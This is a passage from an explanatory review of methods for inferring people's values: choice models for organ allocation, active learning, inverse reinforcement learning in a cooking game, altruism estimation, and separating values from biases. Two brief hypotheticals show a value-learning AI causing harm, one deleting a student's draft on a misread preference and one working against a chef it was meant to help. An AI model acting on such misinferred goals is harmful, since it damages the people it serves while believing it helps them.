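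When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed. For breaking ties, the ranking matters much more than the exact numbers. This makes small errors in the weights less worrying, but the exact numbers would matter in a system that used them to decide how many life-years to give up for something else. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and would want patients, donors and doctors involved before anyone used such weights on real people.

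Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people which patient should get an organ. They think this confuses means with ends, because people design the allocation rule when they should be saying what it ought to achieve. In their study of heart transplants, each option is a set of results for the whole system. One option might offer 10.4 life-years per donor instead of 9.7 and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but fewer transplants for patients from poor areas.

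These questions fit policy-making well, and they let a computer search for the policy that scores best according to the answers. But they leave out any moral consideration that isn't an outcome. None of the six outcomes in the study accounts for the view that a patient has a stronger claim because he has waited longer, or a weaker one because of how he has behaved.

### Choosing the next question

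People will answer only so many questions like these. In the heart study, participants who dropped out did so after about eight questions on average. Researchers can use active learning, which chooses each new question based on earlier answers, to try to learn more from each one.

Suppose a designer already knows that someone values a dependent child at between 0 and 16 life-years. The designer could ask about a patient with one child who would gain 10 years and a patient with none who would gain 18. If the person chooses the parent, they value a child at more than 8 years, and if they choose the other patient, they value a child at less than 8. Either answer halves the range, and four such answers narrow it to a single year. A random question might offer the parent 10 years and the other patient 40. The designer already knows the person will choose the other patient, so the answer adds no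 information.

The same principle applies with several features. One common method is to ask about the pair that the current model scores as closest to a tie. Another is to track every set of weights that remains plausible and choose the pair whose answer should reveal the most about which set is right. Choosing questions in these ways can greatly reduce the number needed. In simulations with six features, Zilberstein and colleagues found that 250 random questions were not enough to reach the precision they wanted. With 26 real participants, their own active method reached it in about 40 questions on average, though one person needed 74.

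The saving depends on reliable early answers. If the person values a child at nine years but answers the first question wrongly, the designer will search only below eight and never reach nine. Zilberstein and colleagues tested a method based on this kind of halving. It needed very few questions when the simulated answers were perfect, but it lost more accuracy than any other method they tried when the answers contained mistakes.

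Moral questions may be especially prone to this problem, since people often work out what they think as they answer and can answer the same question differently on another day. In an earlier paper, much the same team that ran the interview study used simulated people to find out when active learning stops being worthwhile (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*). They compared two active methods with randomly chosen questions, asked up to 50 questions, and tested each fitted model on 1,000 new pairs.

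In some simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. With five features and an early change, the better active method recovered and overtook random questions, in one case within ten questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit weights the person no longer held.

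In other cases, the designer had assumed the wrong kind of model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules instead of adding up weights, and some relied on features the designer had left out. The advantage of active learning shrank as the assumed model got further from the true one, and it often vanished.

The better active method still beat random questions when the person had fixed weights but sometimes made random errors in close cases. It rarely did when the weights themselves varied randomly from one question to the next.

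These results all come from simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Keswani and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as giving less weight to early answers or fitting a more flexible model, but most require the designer to know in advance which problem to expect. An easy precaution is to mix in some random questions. If the model predicts the answers to those badly, the designer has reason to suspect that the actively chosen questions have skewed the model.

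### What people describe that a weighted sum cannot hold

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each participant discussed which features of a patient should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained why. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them thought the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do, and did not want to weigh one case against the other. Several considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others ignored differences they considered small, such as two years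 on the waiting list.

A weighted sum of the raw numbers can't represent this. Suppose someone adds 0.8 to a patient's score for having any children and nothing for further children. Other things equal, this person picks a patient with one child over a patient with none 69% of the time, and a patient with two children over a patient with one 50% of the time. If the designer asks both questions equally often and fits a single weight per child, the weight comes out at about 0.4, as in the invented example. The model then predicts 60% for both questions, which is about right on average but too low for the first and too high for the second.

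The participants' weights also shifted from case to case. Two participants thought a patient's children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Some let one feature decide when the choice was hard, while others gave each patient points, which is close to a weighted sum.

A designer can build some of this into the features. Replacing the number of children with "has children" captures that threshold, and adding a feature that equals 1 only for parents under 50 lets the model count children only for younger patients. But the designer has to know which features to add, and the right features differ from person to person.

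Doubt is harder to represent. Four participants changed their minds about whether something mattered while explaining their views. One had dismissed a patient's future working hours as irrelevant, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients. One made a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The logistic model reduces all this to a single probability. A prediction of 0.5 could describe someone who thinks the two patients have equal claims, someone who is torn between them, or someone who would rather not choose.

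The interviews don't prove that people decide the way they describe. Explanations given afterwards may be tidier than the thinking behind them, and three pairs per person are too few to check. When the interviewers presented five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing features came closest to their own, although they couldn't put exact numbers on the weights.

### Whether a simple model predicts well enough

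A weighted sum might predict people's choices even if it misdescribes how they think. Cousins and colleagues tested this on choices about who should get a kidney, made by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. For each person, they fitted a logistic model and a more flexible model that could learn thresholds and let one feature change the effect of others. The logistic model predicted 90% of choices correctly in the first study and 89% in the second, while the flexible model predicted 90% correctly in both.

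Even for a participant whose choices showed clear thresholds, the gain was small, from 76% to 78%. But the flexible model revealed two patterns in that person's choices that the logistic model missed. Having one dependant instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and life-years counted only for patients with no dependants.

The heart study supports the same conclusion. The fitted weights predicted 76% of answers to ten new random questions per person, or 80% excluding questions where the participant had found the options too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. The weights predicted 82% of their answers, while language models given the explanations predicted 79% at best. That difference is only four answers out of 130, so it is little evidence that the weights are better, but even with the explanations, the language models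 did not outperform the weights.

Crude weights do well on average because, in many pairs, most of the features favour the same patient, so any sensible model will make the same prediction. The models' predictions differ in a minority of cases, which may be the ones that matter most to the people involved.

Since an average isn't enough for a fair test, the designer should also set aside some of each person's choices, fit the weights to the rest, and see how well they predict the choices set aside. Cousins and colleagues held back 30% and repeated this with 20 different splits. The test questions should be random or typical of real cases, since an active method selects questions that are hard to predict. There should also be many of them, because if a model gets eight out of ten right for one person, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

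The result should also be compared with benchmarks. A crude rule, such as always choosing the patient with more life-years to gain, gives a lower benchmark, and the person's agreement with their own earlier answers gives a rough upper one. The model's probabilities should be checked too. When the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being chosen, the person should choose that patient about 70% of the time.

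To find out whether a threshold matters, the designer can use pairs for which the rival models predict different choices, such as one child against none and two against one. Telling 69% from 50% reliably requires about 100 choices of each kind, though fewer from someone more consistent. A mother is unlikely to answer 200 questions about her daughter's secrets. The designer could much more quickly ask her whether a second missed afternoon matters as much as the first, then use a few well-chosen pairs to check whether her choices match her answer.

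Finally, the designer should test the model on extreme cases, particularly if a system will use it to search for the best option. With the weights in the invented example, a patient gets 4 points for having ten children, as much as for 80 extra years of life. Hardly any survey respondents would have been asked about such a patient, so the model could predict nearly every recorded choice correctly and still be badly wrong about this patient.

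## Inferring values from a continuing stream of actions

The answer to one question about kidneys did not change the next question. At home, what someone does now affects what can happen later. If the mother leaves her daughter's messages unread on Monday, the girl may still be confiding in her on Friday. From Monday alone, a model could infer that the mother doesn't much care what the messages say, but with Friday included, it could infer that she cares a great deal and would rather her daughter told her herself.

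### States, actions and later consequences

Designers describe a stream of behaviour as a sequence of states and actions. A state summarises the situation at one moment, including, for example, whether the girl seems upset and what her mother already knows. An action is something the person can do in that state. Designers also have to know or estimate how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. The reward function scores every step, and a person who follows it chooses actions based on the total reward they are likely to bring, including rewards from later steps.

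The state has to include everything that affects the next decision. If it leaves out the mother's promise not to look, the model can attribute her restraint only to the features it does include, such as the time of day.

### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used it to study how readily people share onions in a cooking game. Their procedure has four steps:

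1. Propose a reward function. Theirs was a small neural network that turned nine features of the game, such as where the player stood and who was holding an onion, into a single reward. Its first settings were arbitrary.
2. Compute the behaviour it predicts. A reinforcement learning program finds a policy that collects a lot of this reward.
3. Compare. The program works out how often the policy reaches each state and how often the human players did.
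4. Adjust. States that people reached more often than the policy did get a higher reward, and states they reached less often get a lower one.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two sets of counts are close. In the recorded games, players gave away about 16% of the onions they picked up. If the policy gave away only 5%, the adjustment would raise the reward for helping. The second step takes the most computation, because each small change to the reward function means solving a new reinforcement learning problem.

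Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. They assumed that the person acts optimally, and showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Maximum-entropy methods, which Oliveira and colleagues used, partly address this ambiguity by predicting behaviour that matches the record on average but is otherwise as random as possible. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2016, a person and a machine are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine trained this way can learn to behave well without representing what a particular value means.

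### The likelihood of a whole sequence

People don't always choose the best action, so a model needs to allow for noise. The usual way is to extend the logistic choice rule to several options and to later consequences. In state *s*, the chance that a person chooses action *a* is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *b*)),

where the sum covers every available action *b*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking *a* now plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. The number *β* measures consistency. At 0 the person chooses at random, and as it grows the person almost always picks the best action.

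For a sequence of *T* steps, the chances multiply:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ | reward function) = P(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × … × P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), with *t* = *T*.

The full probability also includes the chance of each new state given the last action, but that chance is the same under every reward function, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a likelihood of this kind for several people acting at once and average over *β* because nobody knows in advance how consistent the people are.

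In an invented version of the cooking game, a player holding an onion can cook it or share it, and *β* is 1. Under a selfish reward function, *Q* is 2.2 higher for cooking than for sharing, because sharing takes time the player could have spent on soup. The chance of sharing is then 1/(1 + exp(2.2)), or about 0.1. An altruistic reward function also gives credit for the partner's onion, which narrows the gap to 0.85 and raises the chance of sharing to about 0.3.

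### Updating after each action

A system that watches people for months can't refit everything each time somebody acts. Online updating instead revises the system's beliefs as each action arrives. If the two reward functions above are the only hypotheses, and there is no reason to favour either, each starts with a probability of 0.5. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

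| What the player does | Chance if selfish | Chance if altruistic | Probability of altruistic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.75 |
| Doesn't share | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.525/(0.225 + 0.525) = 0.70 |
| Shares | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.21/(0.03 + 0.21) = 0.875 |

The refusal only slightly lowers the probability that the player is altruistic, because even an altruistic player is expected to keep most onions. Sharing is rarer, so it is stronger evidence of altruism.

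The method needs only the current probabilities and the latest action, so a family's assistant could delete each event after using it. But if none of the hypotheses is true, the method can still give one of them a high probability. Someone who shares 40 onions out of 200 fits neither the altruistic nor the selfish hypothesis, yet Bayes' rule would put the altruistic one at about 98% because it fits slightly better. With 36 onions, the selfish one would be at 84%. To catch this, the designer can check the most probable hypothesis against simple counts. The altruistic one predicts about 60 shared onions, give or take 13, so 40 is well outside that range. Adding hypotheses with other chances of sharing, such as 0.2, would fix this example.

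The calculation also treats every action as independent evidence. If the mother leaves the messages unread on ten nights because of one promise, the system may count a single decision ten times.

### Learning from 300 players

Oliveira and colleagues wanted to know whether a system could learn a community's values by observation, as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos there as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

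The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver. The chef on the left has onions close by, while the one on the right has to walk much further for them. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this leaves less time to make their own soups.

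Each participant played three 60-second rounds with a partner who, unknown to them, was a computer program. In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easier side, and the partner called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, the participant had the harder side. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a partner that left onions for them, and the other half got one that never did.

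In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers cut the recordings of this round into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. They fitted one reward function to the Latino participants' sequences and another to the White participants'. For comparison, they fitted a third to sequences that all ended in sharing, and a fourth to sequences that all ended in cooking.

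On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one, compared with 1 in the all-sharing function and 0 in the all-cooking one. The learned rewards put the groups in the same order as their behaviour did, but treating them as a direct measure of generosity would overstate the difference. The Latino value is more than three times the White one, although Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as much as White participants.

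A reward function is more useful than a simple count of shared onions because a system can apply it in new situations. Oliveira and colleagues tested this in six new kitchen layouts, without further training. For each layout, they divided the average reward along a path that ended in sharing by the average along a path that ended in cooking. This ratio was higher for the Latino reward function in every layout, and fairly high for both functions in layouts where sharing took fewer steps than cooking.

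They then tried a task outside the kitchen, in which a program starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both have unpredictable expenses, and the program earns a much larger salary. At each of 100 steps, the program can keep its money or donate one unit. The researchers translated the kitchen rewards by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and added a penalty for running out of money. The program using rewards learned from Latino participants donated more often than the one using rewards learned from White participants. Both programs also tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

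No participants played the new layouts or the donation task, so the researchers did not compare the predictions with people's behaviour in either test. The results show only that the difference between the two reward functions carries over to other settings, not whether the difference between the two groups does. The donation result is hardly surprising, since the program with the higher number for the other agent's welfare gave more. The researchers suggest asking Latino and White participants to play the donation game, and say that a mismatch with the predictions would mean the system had misread the culture.

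In the kitchen game, participants whose partner had helped them in the second round shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first. Those whose partner had not helped them shared about as many as before.

### What a minute of play can show about a culture

Sharing varied widely within each group. The standard deviation was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, larger than the average in both cases. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Even in this game, an assistant could therefore infer very little about how much a family shares from knowing that the family is Latino.

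Gender also complicates the comparison. Men shared more than women in the first round, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. The Latino group still shared more after the researchers adjusted for gender. But the researchers trained the reward functions on each group's own sequences, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may come from gender.

The way they measured sharing could matter too. They divided onions shared by soups delivered, so a slow cook who gives away one onion and delivers two soups scores higher than a fast cook who gives away one and delivers five. Everyone on the main recruitment platform also earned $2 however many soups they delivered, so helping didn't reduce their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might have differed less, or more, if it had.

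The effect of being helped is the strongest reason not to treat these numbers as measures of a culture's values. One minute with a generous partner changed how much people shared by a factor at least as large as the difference between the groups, and the groups differed significantly only in the first round. Participants may have valued returning favours. A reward function that scores only where the onions are can't represent that, because its states don't include what the partner did earlier. Inference with that function would attribute the extra sharing to greater concern for the other chef.

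People's behaviour in a game can also depend on how they understand it. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Lee Cronk in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he presented it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If changing the description can change what people do, a single game can't establish how generous they are in general.

The study shows that inverse reinforcement learning can recover a small average difference in one kind of helping from ordinary play. The researchers did not ask participants whether they endorsed their own behaviour, so that remains unknown. They point out that a system that learns from a community in this way would also learn its prejudices, and they suggest filtering what the system takes in and what it does.

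A group average may still be a useful starting point for someone new to the system, as long as the system revises it quickly. In the worked example above, starting the altruistic hypothesis at 0.6 instead of 0.5 would have raised the final probability only from 0.875 to 0.913. A starting value close to 0 or 1 would amount to stereotyping and be much harder to correct.

### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

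The mother and father may both say they value their daughter's privacy and still act differently. They may give privacy different weights, or they may have different ideas of what it requires. If the father thinks privacy covers her friends' messages and the mother thinks it covers only their daughter's own, comparing the weights they give it will be misleading.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a given list of the values that matter in a setting, then learn in two separate stages. In the first stage, experts compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves a particular value than the other. A neural network learns a reward function for that value from these comparisons. In the second stage, the researchers keep the reward functions fixed and use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate only the weight that each agent gives to each value.

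The experts have to say how much better one sequence is than another because the size of the difference can change which choice the model predicts. In one example from the paper, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver takes the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. If the first stage had estimated the gap in sustainability as 0.5 instead of 0.8, the model would have predicted the city route.

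The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters deal with a fire in a tall building, and the two values are professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as waiting for the right equipment, and proximity means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. Six firefighters weighted the two values differently, from all professionalism to all proximity. The method recovered every weight to within about 0.002, and the learned models ranked more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of sequences correctly.

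The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The method predicted the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two-thirds to efficiency. The method estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and one who also cares about fuel often choose the same route.

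The error doesn't matter much while the roads stay the same, although the model for this driver ranked only 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. It could matter in a city where the fastest road uses the most fuel, because the model might send the driver on a slower route to save fuel they don't care about. In the family's home, being honest with the mother and keeping the daughter safe usually call for the same action. To learn which matters more to the father, the assistant needs occasions when the two conflict, however many ordinary evenings it has observed.

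These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents really did add up weighted values, and the researchers gave the second stage each agent's exact policy, whereas a real system would have only a limited record of behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone in the setting understands each value in roughly the same way, which the researchers say may not hold in a multicultural society. For the parents who disagree about what privacy covers, the first stage would need to produce two reward functions instead of one, and the weights would no longer be comparable.

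Another assumption is that agents act on their values and consider their other needs only to break ties. Few people do this. A father may offer to pick up his daughter from a party because he worries about her, or because he wants to leave a dull dinner.

### Separating altruism from self-interest

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat altruism as a weight on other people's rewards. If *r* is what a person gets from an action for themselves, their total reward is

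*R* = *r* + *λ* × (the average of the other people's *r*).

A person with *λ* = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with *λ* = 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as their own. A person with a negative *λ* gains from others' losses.

Observing someone in only one group may not reveal *λ*. Suppose the father makes pancakes whenever he has breakfast with his daughter, who loves them. If her enjoyment is worth 4, he could have *λ* = 0 and value pancakes at 3 for himself, or he could have *λ* = 0.5 and value them at 1, since 1 + 0.5 × 4 is also 3. His son values pancakes at −2. At breakfast with his son, the self-interested father still gets 3 from making them, but the altruistic one gets 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. If he doesn't make pancakes for his son, he is probably altruistic.

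This works because the example gives us the children's tastes. A real system has to infer everyone's tastes and altruism together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this is possible if each person appears in two different groups and the change of companions sufficiently alters what that person's own actions lead to. Everyone must also choose according to the noisy-choice rule, given what the others do. The behaviour then determines each *λ* exactly, and each person's own rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. In the best case, three groups are enough.

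They tested the idea in randomly generated games with three players drawn from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, their preferred method estimated altruism with an error of 0.352 using data from one group and 0.024 using the same amount of data from several groups. A second method, based directly on the likelihood of the sequences, improved only from 0.059 with one group to 0.040 with several. How much the extra groups help therefore depends on the method, although the researchers found inference from a single group extremely difficult in four-player games.

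They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all of them were slightly hostile, with *λ* between −0.25 and 0. After the system had learned from the chefs' behaviour, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and varied its altruism. When the system had learned from all three pairs of chefs, raising the AI's altruism made the remaining chef better off, almost as much as if the AI had known the chef's true rewards. With a competing method that learned from one pair, raising the AI's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. The rewards inferred by that method partly reflected the chefs' hostility, so an AI that pursued those rewards could work against the chef it was supposed to help.

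The same mistake could happen at home. If the daughter slams doors to annoy her brother, an assistant that has only seen them together may conclude that she likes noise. Families do provide some variety. For example, the father has breakfast with different people on different days, and an assistant could learn from these differences without staging anything.

But all the players in these experiments were simulated, and the model assumes that they know one another's tastes and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. The second assumption is a serious problem for families, because a father usually cares more about his daughter than about her friends. His *λ* therefore depends on who he is with, and the method could wrongly attribute his favouritism to a difference in taste. Giving him a separate weight for each person would be more realistic, but it would add unknowns, and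 the proof doesn't cover that case.

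## Separating what people value from their mistakes and prejudices

The methods so far assume that people mostly choose what they value and that their slips are random. The mother's late-night reading breaks this assumption if it is a lapse that recurs whenever she is worried. A model that allows only for random slips would treat every such night as evidence that she values reading the messages, and after enough nights it would assign that conclusion a probability close to one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a similar case, in which a smoker smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

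### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks whether a machine could infer a person's values and their pattern of mistakes together. The paper represents values as a reward function and calls whatever turns them into actions a "planner". A perfectly rational planner produces the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, but a real person's planner includes forgetfulness, temptation and false beliefs. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

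To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if the machine pairs it with a suitable planner. At least four pairs would explain why the mother leaves the messages alone during the day:

- She values her daughter's privacy and acts on it competently.
- She wants to invade her daughter's privacy and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
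- She values nothing, and a fixed routine produces her actions.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake.

These pairs make the same predictions in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot tell them apart. This problem is worse than the one with the father's pancakes, where seeing him with different children was enough.

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has three steps:

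1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be hardly longer than a program for the simplest pair that fits.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into the "fixed routine" pair or the "for its own sake" pair. Those two are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign on the reward function and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so a person's true values and their exact opposite come out about equally simple.

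The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because the true pair could have a one-letter name in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the two empty ones. They argue that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, so an account of someone's biases must contain a lot that isn't in the behaviour. If the conjecture is false, the true pair ties with the empty pairs instead of losing to them, and it still ties with its opposite.

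People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which aims are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they did not get from observation alone. The modest assumption that people tend to pursue what they want is enough to rule out the interpretation that the mother always defeats her own purposes. But it doesn't settle whether she lapses when she reads at midnight or is only pretending when she holds back at noon, and an assistant is much more likely to face that kind of question.

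### What an experiment adds

Suppose a charity asks the father for money whenever he visits its website, but giving means filling in a long form. He gives 5% of the time. Under the logistic choice rule, his score for giving is the value he puts on it minus the effort of the form. A value of 1 and an effort of 3.94 give a score of −2.94, so the probability that he gives is 1/(1 + exp(2.94)), or about 0.05. Any other value and effort with the same difference fit his behaviour equally well.

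| Value of giving | Effort of the form | Chance of giving with the form | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.94 | 5% | 73% |
| 3 | 5.94 | 5% | 95% |
| −2.94 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

Ten thousand more visits to the same page would produce about 500 donations on every row. If the charity replaced the form with a single button, 20 visits would produce about 15, 19 or 1 donations, depending on the row, which is usually enough to tell the rows apart. The charity should choose at random which visits get the button, because if the father saw it only in December, his generosity at Christmas could look like the effect of removing the form.

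Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods with those of machine learning and give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been very high and has varied little. Researchers estimated what buyers wanted from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under a lower one. With so little variation, such a forecast relies heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose.

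Even with an experiment, we need a normative assumption to rule out some explanations. For example, a man who values giving at −1, enjoys forms at 3.94, and tends to pick whichever option is worse for him would also give 5% of the time with the form and 73% without it. The experiment also can't show whether the effort of filling in the form is a good reason not to give or an excuse. If the father has little free time in the evenings, he may be right not to bother. But if he keeps meaning to give and never gets round to it, the assistant could help by offering to fill in the form.

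### Assuming particular biases

Evans and colleagues built two known human failings into the model. The first was false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and the second was hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close at hand. In its simplest form, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. But on the thirtieth day they take the $100, because the $110 is still a day away and counts for only 110/2 = $55.

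In their example, a person walks through a small grid of streets towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. A second person takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Only the second foresaw the temptation, but both may prefer the café. Given three walks, two of which ended with doughnuts, the model with hyperbolic discounting put the chance that the walker preferred the café at 59%. A model without it inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

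Both figures are close to an even split, and agreement with human judges doesn't prove a model right, since the judges could share a mistake. Evans and colleagues want a better standard for testing such models, but they do show that counting choices can give a different answer from explaining them.

This approach requires the designer to know which failing caused the behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates the work a paper needs, allows two weeks for it and ends up writing through the night. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

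*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models another failing, which is that people plan using a simplified picture of the scene because they don't notice everything in it. The method calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each simplified picture the person might have had, then estimates which habits of attention make the whole record of actions most probable. This could matter in moral cases, since a man who walks past someone lying in a doorway may be callous or may not have seen them. But the calculation requires a list of all the possible pictures, and the paper offers only preliminary answers about when behaviour can reveal these habits.

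### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried not to assume in advance which mistake people make. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to plan like each kind of person, then searched for the rewards that would make the network's plans match that person's moves. They scored each set of inferred rewards by how much of the maximum true reward a rational agent would collect by pursuing it.

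The method assumed that people planned in the same way on similar boards. It also required the researchers either to know the true rewards on some boards or to assume that people were nearly rational. Its average score was about 90% when they knew those rewards and 86% when they assumed near-rationality. The same network scored 80% when the researchers assumed that everyone was noisily rational, and 67% when they assumed perfect rationality.

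But the network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the network scored about 87%, while an exact calculation scored 98%. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. However, the exact calculation scored only 9% when the person chose noisily.

Removing the assumption of near-rationality without supplying any known rewards cut the score to about 3%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Yet this version predicted a rational person's moves on rearranged boards better than the version that kept the assumption, by 72% to 64%. Anyone choosing between the two by the standard check, which tests a model on behaviour not used to train it, would therefore have picked the one that had inferred almost nothing about what the person wanted.

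For a family, the assumption about planning may be harder to defend. If the assistant knows what the mother wants when she plans a train journey, it could learn how she misjudges time. But she may make quite different mistakes when she is frightened for her daughter.

### When mistakes and doubts are informative

A mistake can reveal a preference that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. This helps an observer only if they know that the person is an optimist.

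People's choices while they are still learning can reveal their preferences for a similar reason. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana at random. An experienced person knows that the buttons make no difference, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple tends to press the same button again if they like apples, and to try the other if they don't.

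In a larger simulation with 25 possible sets of preferences, the observer inferred more about preferences from learners than from experienced people when both chose very noisily, and less when both chose consistently. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner had fixed habits, the probability it gave the true preferences was barely above the initial 4% even after 181 attempts. It mostly did better when it assumed the right general kind of learning, even with the details wrong. No real people took part, so it remains unclear how well such models describe human learning.

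*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people are less sure of the facts, their preferences between two kinds of error are easier to identify, and that this can work even if their decisions aren't optimal. Suppose the mother checks on her daughter when she thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, but not at 5%. If she is weighing the errors consistently, she treats a missed danger as between 9 and 19 times as bad as a needless check, since 0.9/0.1 is 9 and 0.95/0.05 is 19. If she always knew whether there was danger, she would act the same way whatever the ratio, so her choices wouldn't reveal it.

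### Asking which actions were mistakes

The assistant could also ask the mother whether she regrets reading the messages. Her answer would help separate her values from her mistakes in a way that further observation can't, provided the assistant assumes that people are usually right about their own mistakes. That is itself a normative assumption. A system that treated her words as just more behaviour would have to explain them with another planner and another reward function, and still couldn't tell her values from her mistakes.

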